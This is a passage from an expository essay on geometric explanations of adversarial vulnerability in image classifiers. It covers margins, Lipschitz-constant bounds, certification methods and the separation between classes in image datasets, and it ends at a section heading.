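# Lipschitz constants, smoothness and harmonicity of classifiers as explanations of adversarial vulnerability

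## Adversarial perturbations and what a geometric explanation has to show

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a classifier's decision. In the usual example, an attacker shifts each pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the image correctly gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent demonstration in the same year. Some of the many explanations proposed since then concern the geometry of the function that the network computes. They consider its steepness, measured by its Lipschitz constant; its curvature, or how much it bends; and its harmonicity, or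 how close each of its values is to the average of the values around it. Judging these explanations requires definitions, a worked example and an agreed criterion for success.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. Most networks end with a softmax, a formula that turns the scores, called logits, into probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the decision.

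The margin at x is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It is zero on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. The adversarial distance of x is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the decision. By convention, a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary counts. The two quantities have different units, since the margin is a difference between scores while the adversarial distance is a distance between inputs. They are easy to confuse because the literature on support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, traditionally uses "margin" to mean the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary.

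The length of a perturbation depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The public leaderboard RobustBench, as *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 meets the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without the norm and the perturbation size.

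### Attacks, adversarial training and certificates

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the scores fit the correct label worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the input back inside the permitted set if it has strayed out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on it. Their adversarial training seeks the network parameters that minimise the average of the worst loss within the permitted set:

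min over parameters θ of the average, over labelled examples (x, y), of max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

At each training step, an attack approximates the inner maximum, and the network then learns from the perturbed input instead of the original. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under a strong attack of this type, which was notable in 2017.

That figure is an empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The usual attack today is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four methods. Robust accuracy falls sharply as the permitted perturbation grows. For adversarially trained networks of one modest architecture on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports about 47% at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

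A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Certified accuracy counts only the test inputs for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to the stated size causes an error. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate relies on an upper bound. One simple way to get an upper bound is to replace each input coordinate with an interval and carry the intervals through the network layer by layer. The resulting box contains every reachable output, but usually also many outputs that cannot occur. Exact verification is NP-hard, so it is often infeasible for large networks. For a fixed network, norm and perturbation size, the true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy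 and the accuracy measured under attack. A wide gap may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and we cannot tell which from the two figures alone.

### The linear case

Much of the geometry already appears in the simplest classifier, which has two classes and decides by the sign of a single function f(x) = w·x + b. Here f is the difference between two linear scores, and |f(x)| is the margin. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. The perturbation r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which runs straight along the weight vector, has exactly this length. Hence

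adversarial distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

Multiplying w and b by ten makes the function ten times steeper but does not change the distance. When distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the denominator becomes ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, by the same argument. With more than two classes, one computes the ratio for each rival class, using the differences in score and weight vector between the predicted class and that rival, and takes the smallest ratio.

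*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the formula into an attack on networks. The algorithm replaces the network near the current point with its linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the decision changes. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 0.2% of the image's length for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network, and 20% for a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the true distances may be smaller.

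If the perturbation instead points along a unit vector v drawn uniformly at random, a step of length t changes the score by t‖w‖₂cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. The boundary therefore lies at a distance |f(x)|/(‖w‖₂|cos θ|) along that line. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along w, cos θ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of the n coordinates of v add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/n. A typical |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√n, so a typical random step must be about √n times as long as the adversarial one to reach the boundary, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image.

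In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured robustness to random noise by the radius of the largest sphere around x on which at most a fraction ε of the points receive the other label. They proved that for linear classifiers this radius exceeds the adversarial distance by a factor of order √n, with constants that depend on ε. For n = 3,072 and ε = 1%, their bounds put the factor between roughly 17 and 38. The factor √n ≈ 55 therefore describes a typical direction but overstates the radius that is safe in nearly all directions.

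Their experiment with a linear support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s fits this well. With every image scaled to length 1, the average adversarial distance was 0.08 and the average noise radius, again at 1%, was 0.97, about 12 times as large. A normal approximation to cos θ also predicts a ratio of 12 for 784 pixels. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, about nine times the average adversarial distance.

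The relation carries over surprisingly well to networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that when an attacker is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) times the adversarial distance, provided that the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is flat enough. On two small networks and two ImageNet networks, the average measured ratio was within 10% of this prediction, even when m was a hundredth of n. In a subspace of that size, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the adversarial distance, which may still be invisible on a large photograph.

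A similar disproportion appears under the ℓ∞ norm. If the weights have average absolute size a, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εan, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves further. If the signs of the moves are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the shift is only about εa√n when the weights are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues started from this worst-case sum when they argued that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples in networks.

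The √n gap is a ratio that is the same for every w, every b and every x off the boundary. It explains why some classifiers withstand noise but fail under attack, but not why the adversarial distance is small.

A toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues in 2015 isolates that second matter. Images in one class contain a vertical line and are slightly brighter, by an amount a in each pixel; images in the other class contain a horizontal line and are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, and its adversarial distance is a√n, where n is the number of pixels, so the distance goes to zero as a does. For 2 × 2 images with a = 0.05, it is 0.1. On 2 × 2 images, a quadratic classifier that multiplies neighbouring pixels, and so detects the orientation of the line, also makes no errors, but its adversarial distance is about 0.71 whatever the value of a. Accuracy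 therefore does not determine the adversarial distance, which must depend on how the function behaves between and around the data points.

### The discovery and the picture of rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues had found their perturbations by numerical optimisation, searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They tried several networks on MNIST, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a very large network trained on frames from YouTube, and reported success on every sample. On MNIST, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0% on a network with a test error near 1.5%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% accuracy.

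From this contrast, they suggested that adversarial inputs occupy "pockets" of very low probability. Random sampling around an example almost never hits these pockets, yet they lie near virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers have zero total length on the line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) made the analogy concrete with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but reverses its answer on the rationals. This classifier almost never errs on a random number, yet it has errors arbitrarily close to every input. The objection that followed seems right: nobody had explained how training would produce such a strange rule, beyond suggesting that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

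The linear case further weakens the argument for pockets. The inputs on the wrong side of a linear boundary fill an entire half-space, yet random noise of moderate size seldom reaches it. So when random noise fails to produce errors, that is poor evidence that errors are rare or scattered.

### Four tests for an explanation

By 2019 researchers had proposed conflicting explanations of adversarial vulnerability. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, listed near-linearity or smoothness of the decision function, high curvature of the decision boundary, and closeness of the boundary to the data, and saw no consensus among researchers. Two years later *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* criticized earlier work for calling networks both too linear and too nonlinear, and argued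 that none of the existing qualitative ideas gave a simple explanation that could be tested experimentally. Some of this disagreement arises because "explains" can mean several claims that need different evidence, and four questions distinguish them.

A proof can establish whether the property is sufficient for robustness. The proof should give a numerical radius within which the decision cannot change, because a guarantee is useless if that radius is far below one step of pixel intensity. It should also apply to accurate classifiers, since a function that gives every input the same label has an infinite adversarial distance everywhere but cannot distinguish between classes.

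Proving that a property is sufficient for robustness does not show that classifiers without it are vulnerable. A single accurate classifier that lacks the property, but whose decision boundary stays well away from the data, is enough to show that its absence does not guarantee vulnerability. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a perturbation, but warned that large bounds do not by themselves show that adversarial examples exist. A property whose absence does not guarantee vulnerability may still matter as one of several ways to achieve robustness.

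A geometric explanation has to show that changing the property changes robustness. If robust networks tend to have the property and fragile ones tend to lack it, adversarial training might have produced both the property and the robustness. Better evidence comes from imposing the property on a network during training, keeping accuracy as constant as possible, and measuring how the adversarial distance changes. The choice of measure matters because an intervention that only makes the gradients less useful to an attack will raise empirical robust accuracy without changing the true distances. Certified accuracy avoids this error, but it can rise just because a network has become easier to verify.

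It should be possible to state the property without assuming the adversarial distance. "The decision boundary passes close to most inputs" is necessary and sufficient for vulnerability because it restates that the adversarial distance is small. In general, the closer a property comes to being equivalent to robustness, the more one should suspect that it is robustness under another name. Measurement can introduce the same circularity. If an experimenter runs an attack and then records how the function behaves along the resulting perturbation, the outcome of the attack has helped to choose where to look, so a strong correlation with vulnerability is no surprise.

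## The Lipschitz constant and the distance to the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the adversarial distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, and that length is the steepness of the score difference. A network's steepness varies from one input to another, so the formula does not apply directly. But if the steepness never exceeds some number L, the adversarial distance is at least the margin divided by L.

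### The margin bound

Let g be a function that assigns a real number to each input. Its global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input,

L = sup over all x ≠ y of |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖,

where "sup" allows for a ratio that comes arbitrarily close to L without reaching it. The local Lipschitz constant over a ball is the same quantity with x and y both inside that ball. The line 3x + 1 has a constant of 3 everywhere. The function x² has no finite global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2.

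Suppose the classifier assigns x to class c, and let j be a rival class. The score difference g = f_c − f_j is positive at x, and an attacker who wants the label j must bring it down to zero. By the definition of L, a perturbation δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L, so no perturbation shorter than that can make class j win. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a double cone. The graph of g passes through the tip of the cone at x and must stay between two lines of slope +L and −L. The lower line reaches zero at a distance of g(x)/L from x.

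With more than two classes, the smallest ratio among the rivals counts, as in the linear case:

adversarial distance ≥ min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j,

where L_j is the constant of f_c − f_j. The critical rival need not be the runner-up. If class A trails by 1 with L_A = 1, and class B trails by 2 with L_B = 10, the guarantee against A is 1 but the guarantee against B is only 0.2.

Using one constant for the whole vector of scores is often simpler. If a perturbation δ changes that vector by at most L‖δ‖₂, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derive the resulting radius, margin/(√2 L), in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. This bound can be much looser, because a steep term shared by every score, such as 100 times the image's brightness, increases L even though it cancels in every difference and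 doesn't affect the decision.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. For a differentiable g, the constant over a ball is the greatest size of the gradient there, but when perturbations are measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient must be measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This follows from Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, which states that |∇g·δ| is at most ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p. The ℓ2 norm pairs with itself and ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, which is why ‖w‖₁ appeared in the linear formula for ℓ∞ perturbations. One can also convert a finished guarantee from one norm to another, but the result can be much weaker. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

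### Local constants

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point in the input space, however far that point is from the data. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them, so its global constant would reflect only the narrow transition zones. They therefore proved a bound that uses only the gradient near the input x.

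The proof starts from the straight segment between x and x + δ. The change in g along it is the integral, for t from 0 to 1, of ∇g(x + tδ)·δ. Hölder's inequality limits the size of each contribution to ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q ‖δ‖_p. For the decision to change, the total drop must be at least g(x), so

‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x) / (average of ‖∇g‖_q along the segment).

Nobody knows in advance which segment an attacker will take. The next step is therefore to replace the average by L_R, the maximum of ‖∇g‖_q over a ball of radius R around x. This covers only perturbations that stay inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot exceed R:

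adversarial distance ≥ min{ g(x)/L_R, R }.

The inequality holds for every R, so we can choose the R that gives the largest bound. A larger ball raises the cap but may include points where the gradient is larger. For linear classifiers the gradient is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. On networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained local bounds on the constant up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their theorem assumes scores with continuous derivatives, but many networks use the ReLU, max(0, u), which has a corner at zero. Weng and colleagues used one-sided derivatives to extend the result to these networks.

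### Steepness that does not matter

As with a linear classifier, multiplying every score of a network by the same positive number changes its steepness but not its adversarial distances. The margins and the Lipschitz constants scale by the same factor, so the constant alone doesn't indicate how robust the network is. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function (one whose constant is at most 1) with the same accuracy and the same adversarial distances.

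Ordinary training changes the scale of a network's scores. The cross-entropy loss for a correct two-class decision with a margin of 2 is log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. Scaling the scores up tenfold cuts the loss to about two billionths without moving the boundary. Training can therefore make a network much steeper without making it more fragile. Comparing two networks by their Lipschitz constants means little unless the comparison also takes their margins into account.

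Dividing by the margin removes the effect of scale, but the global Lipschitz constant can still give a bound far below the adversarial distance. Suppose the input has one coordinate, with training points of opposite classes at +1 and −1, and let g(x) = tanh(kx) with k > 0, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and crosses zero at the origin. The decision boundary is at 0 for every k, so the adversarial distance is 1. The curve is steepest at the origin, where its slope is k. At x = 1 the margin is tanh(k), so the global lower bound on the adversarial distance is tanh(k)/k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

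| k | Global constant | Global bound | Local bound, R = 0.5 | Local bound, best R | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1 |

For k = 10, the global bound is a tenth of the true distance. But the slope never exceeds 0.002 between 0.5 and 1.5, so a local constant over a ball of radius 0.5 certifies the whole ball. The best choice of R certifies a larger radius. As k rises, this radius grows because the steep part shrinks into a narrow strip around the boundary, while the global bound goes to zero.

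The bound is loose only because it uses the maximum slope instead of the average slope. The average slope between 0 and 1 is tanh(k), and dividing the margin by it gives exactly 1, the true distance to the boundary. The bound is sufficient to prove robustness within a numerical radius, but a large Lipschitz constant does not imply vulnerability. For example, tanh(100x) has a Lipschitz constant of 100, yet it is accurate and as robust as any classifier of these two points can be.

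### Computing the constant

The bound is useful only if someone can find L or an upper bound on it. The oldest method goes back to the layer-by-layer bounds of Szegedy and colleagues. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. For a linear layer Wx + b under the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so its constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. To find each norm, one multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose repeatedly, rescaling it each time, until it converges to the direction that W stretches most. The procedure is fast enough to run during training.

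The product of the layers' constants is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The two would be equal only if the direction each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most, and every ReLU in between were active. Luo and colleagues report an idealised calculation by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) in which these directions are random and independent. In high dimensions, the product then overstates the constant by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so this figure only indicates how quickly the overestimate can grow. Using too large a constant for the activation functions has a similar compounding effect. Luo and colleagues found the sigmoid, an older S-shaped unit, listed with a constant of 1 instead of the correct 1/4, an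 error that inflates the product about a million times over ten layers.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that for some functions, every ReLU network that computes them has a product of layer norms larger than the function's Lipschitz constant. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with first-layer weights of 1 and −1 and second-layer weights of 1 and 1. The layers have ℓ∞ norms of 1 and 2, so the product is 2. They proved that no other choice of weights or depth gives a smaller product. To do this, they added the sizes of all the changes in the function's slope along a line to the slope's absolute values at the two ends. For a ReLU network whose product is k, this total is at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and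 has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. The sine function also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope keeps oscillating, so the product grows without limit as a network approximates it more closely.

A training method that penalises the product therefore rules out some functions that are not steep. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this on MNIST, where strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but then reduced accuracy and stopped helping. The guarantees were about as weak on the training images as on the test images, which suggests that the model was underfitting rather than overfitting.

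The true Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard to compute. The network is piecewise linear, and each pattern of units switched on and off has its own gradient. With n hidden units there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, only some of which can actually occur. Virmaux and Scaman proved that finding the steepest of those is NP-hard for the ℓ2 norm, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast solution. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) links the task for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms to finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge, which is very hard even to approximate. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

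These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Jordan and Dimakis also built an exact method, LipMIP, which represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a standard integer-programming solver. It can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. They do not expect it to scale to large image classifiers and recommend it mainly as a benchmark for faster methods. They also found that automatic differentiation in the PyTorch library can return the wrong slope. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at zero because it sets the slope of a ReLU at its corner to 0. They proved that almost all choices of weights avoid such failures.

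Semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, offers a compromise. The slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so when a unit's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more. This gives a quadratic inequality for each unit. LipSDP (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest t for which these inequalities together prove that squared distances grow at most t-fold, which makes √t an upper bound on L. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) builds a hierarchy of such programs for both global and local constants, and in some cases obtains better bounds in less time than a linear-programming method. All of these methods take far more computation than multiplying norms.

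Methods that relax the problem can still fail to rule out combinations of active units that cannot occur. Huster and colleagues examined a semidefinite bound for two-layer networks that covers every on–off pattern of the hidden units, including impossible ones. The bound gives the correct value of 1 for |x|, but it is too high for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), which is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside. The two units in this function are never on together, but the bound includes the pattern in which both are on, so it gives 2 instead of 1.

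Bounding the Lipschitz constant is easier in a small ball around one input, because many units cannot switch on or off there. An algorithm can treat those units as fixed and assume the worst case only for the rest. Fast-Lip, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues survey, uses this approach to compute a proven local bound. The advantage shrinks as the ball grows, because more units might switch.

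### Estimating the constant by sampling

To handle ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues (2018) estimated the local Lipschitz constant instead of proving a bound on it. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses the gradients at random points in a ball around x. The largest sampled gradient is almost certainly smaller than the true maximum, so the method extrapolates by drawing the points in batches, recording the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme value theory uses this family to model the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, and the fitted upper limit is the estimate of L_R. The score is the margin divided by that estimate, capped at R. A typical run used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or about 200,000 gradients for a single image and rival class.

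An attack gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, and CLEVER was meant to estimate a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gave a counterexample. In it, a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel intensity to one of 255 levels. The images hardly change, and the network remains just as fragile. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the network receives the highest possible score.

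A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER applies only to functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps, which makes the function Lipschitz while keeping the chance of hitting a ramp as small as one likes. With thousands of coordinates the ramps must be extremely narrow, because a sample has a nonzero gradient if even one coordinate lands on a ramp, but this is mathematically possible. As with tanh(kx), the true Lipschitz constant is enormous, so the margin bound computed from it would be close to zero, while the sampled score is at its maximum. The adversarial distance lies between the two, and adding the staircase barely changes it.

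Six months later, CLEVER's inventors replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the score is meant for a network's own designers, who know whether the network rounds its input and can allow for it. Because rounding barely alters the input, they compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, a technique that earlier researchers had introduced to attack such defences. They also take the gradients from the logits, before the softmax can flatten them. On a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average ℓ2 score against the runner-up class was 0.142 over 100 images. Reducing each colour channel to three bits lowered the score to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither transformation falsely raised it. A strong attack on the same images needed an average perturbation of 0.206.

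This answers the staircase but not, I think it is fair to conclude from the logic alone, the objection behind it. 

The substitute gradient belongs to a different function from the one in use, and it helps only a designer who knows that the real gradient is hidden. Goodfellow also warned of failures that give the user a good score and no warning, such as when units are so saturated that the computer rounds their gradients to zero. CLEVER is therefore reasonable evidence about an ordinary network with informative gradients, but it is not a certificate for any network.

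### The signed distance

Huster and colleagues found limits of particular ways of bounding the constant, but did not settle whether a small constant itself restricts what a classifier can do. Béthune and colleagues show that it does not restrict a classifier's decisions, as opposed to its numerical predictions. If two classes occupy disjoint closed sets of inputs, there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose sign gives the correct class on both.

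The signed distance to any decision boundary, however jagged, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. If x and y lie on the same side, the distance from either point to the boundary is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from the other, so s(x) and s(y) differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If they lie on opposite sides, s(x) and s(y) differ by |s(x)| + |s(y)|. The segment between x and y crosses the boundary at some point z, so this sum is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

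The margin bound is exact for this function because the margin |s(x)| is the adversarial distance. The function's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and points along the shortest path to or from the boundary, so an attacker can reach the boundary in one step, −s(x)∇s(x).

Networks can approximate such functions if their architecture suits the task. The 1-Lipschitz networks of Béthune and colleagues replace the ReLU with a unit that sorts pairs of values, which lets them represent |x|. A first layer computes x and −x, the unit sorts them, and the output layer picks the larger. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, so the product of the constants is also 1. One such network learned the signed distance to a Koch snowflake refined four times, a nearly fractal curve. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, with randomly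 assigned labels.

A 1-Lipschitz network that can fit random labels is flexible but not necessarily robust, because it can place its boundary so close to the data that its margins and guarantees are tiny. The data seem to allow larger margins. Huster and colleagues proved that if examples with different labels are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly and tolerates any perturbation shorter than c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that distance is 50/255, about six times the perturbation size usually tested. However, the function in Huster and colleagues' proof puts a small cone around each training example, and they expect it to do poorly on new images.

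### Whether the explanation restates the adversarial distance

Many score functions produce the same decisions. For each of them, the margin at x divided by the Lipschitz constant is at most the adversarial distance, and for the signed distance to the decision boundary the two are equal. The largest possible ratio at x is therefore the adversarial distance. If we explain a classifier's fragility at x by saying that no score function with the same decisions combines a large margin with a small Lipschitz constant, we are only restating that the boundary is close.

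The explanation is not circular if it considers only the scores that the network actually computes. But then tanh(100x) is a counterexample, because its ratio of score to Lipschitz constant is poor and yet it is not fragile. So it seems that the explanation either restates the vulnerability it is meant to explain or is false.

The best reply is that one can compute an upper bound on L from the weights, without an attack or any knowledge of where the boundary lies, and that this bound gives a radius for inputs nobody has tested. Similarly, a speed limit gives a minimum time for a journey before anyone sets out, even though journey time is just distance divided by average speed. Constructing the signed distance, by contrast, requires knowing the boundary first. Béthune and colleagues note that nobody can write down the signed distance for the most accurate possible classifier, because that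 classifier is unknown.

The reply also has a causal part, because limiting L while training with a loss that penalizes small margins affects the adversarial distance itself. If an architecture keeps L at 1 or below, training cannot enlarge the margins by scaling up the scores. It can give an example a margin of 0.5 only by keeping the boundary at least 0.5 away. An experimenter can then check whether the classifier remains accurate.

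The margin bound shows that combining a small Lipschitz constant with large margins is one way to make a classifier robust, which is a narrower claim than that networks are fragile because they are steep. The bound also implies that if a small perturbation changes the decision at an input with a sizeable margin, the score difference must be steep near that input. For example, if the margin is 5 and a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the decision, the gradient of the score difference must reach at least 50 somewhere between the input and the boundary. A large global Lipschitz constant, however, may come from a steep region anywhere in the input space. If the constant falls after robust training, the boundary may have moved away from the data or the scores may only have shrunk, and one has to check the margins to tell which.

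## Whether robust networks have smaller Lipschitz constants

The margin bound implies that a classifier with large margins and a small Lipschitz constant is robust. It does not establish whether an accurate classifier can have both properties on real images, or whether networks that withstand attacks in practice have smaller Lipschitz constants than other networks.

### Room between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images with different labels lie in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with nine classes). For every training image, they found the nearest training image with another label. The table gives the smallest of these ℓ∞ distances, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets. The final column is a control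 with randomly assigned labels; its zero is due to duplicate images.

| Dataset | Perturbation size tested | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

They then proved that such gaps are enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Their result resembles that of Huster and colleagues but covers whole classes instead of a finite set of examples. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. Let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i, divided by r, and assign x to the class with the smallest value. For a member of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving a point changes its distance to a set by at most the distance moved, so each f_i has a Lipschitz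 constant of at most 1/r. A perturbation shorter than r therefore changes each f_i by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1, the other values stay above 1, and the decision does not change. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the perturbation size tested.

Building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues checked whether ordinary architectures can at least represent something similar by training networks with access to the test images. These networks reached a robust accuracy of at least 99.9% on those images for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

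The random labels expose a weakness in the argument. On CIFAR-10 they still leave a gap of 0.125, twice what the theorem requires for perturbations of 0.031. So the theorem also guarantees that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for labels that have nothing to do with the images, and no such classifier could beat chance on new images. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is almost the same with true labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). The gaps therefore seem to depend mainly on how far apart any two photographs are in the ℓ∞ norm.

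Even when a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution, it may be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies problems that some linear classifier solves with perfect accuracy and robustness. For a family of these problems, the lower bound on robust error grows with the input dimension, even though the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on the dimension.

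*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training points from different classes lie very close together, any classifier that fits both must be steep near them. The distances show that, apart from a handful of bad examples, these datasets contain no such pairs at the perturbation sizes usually tested, so close pairs don't explain why networks are steep.

### Steepness by training method

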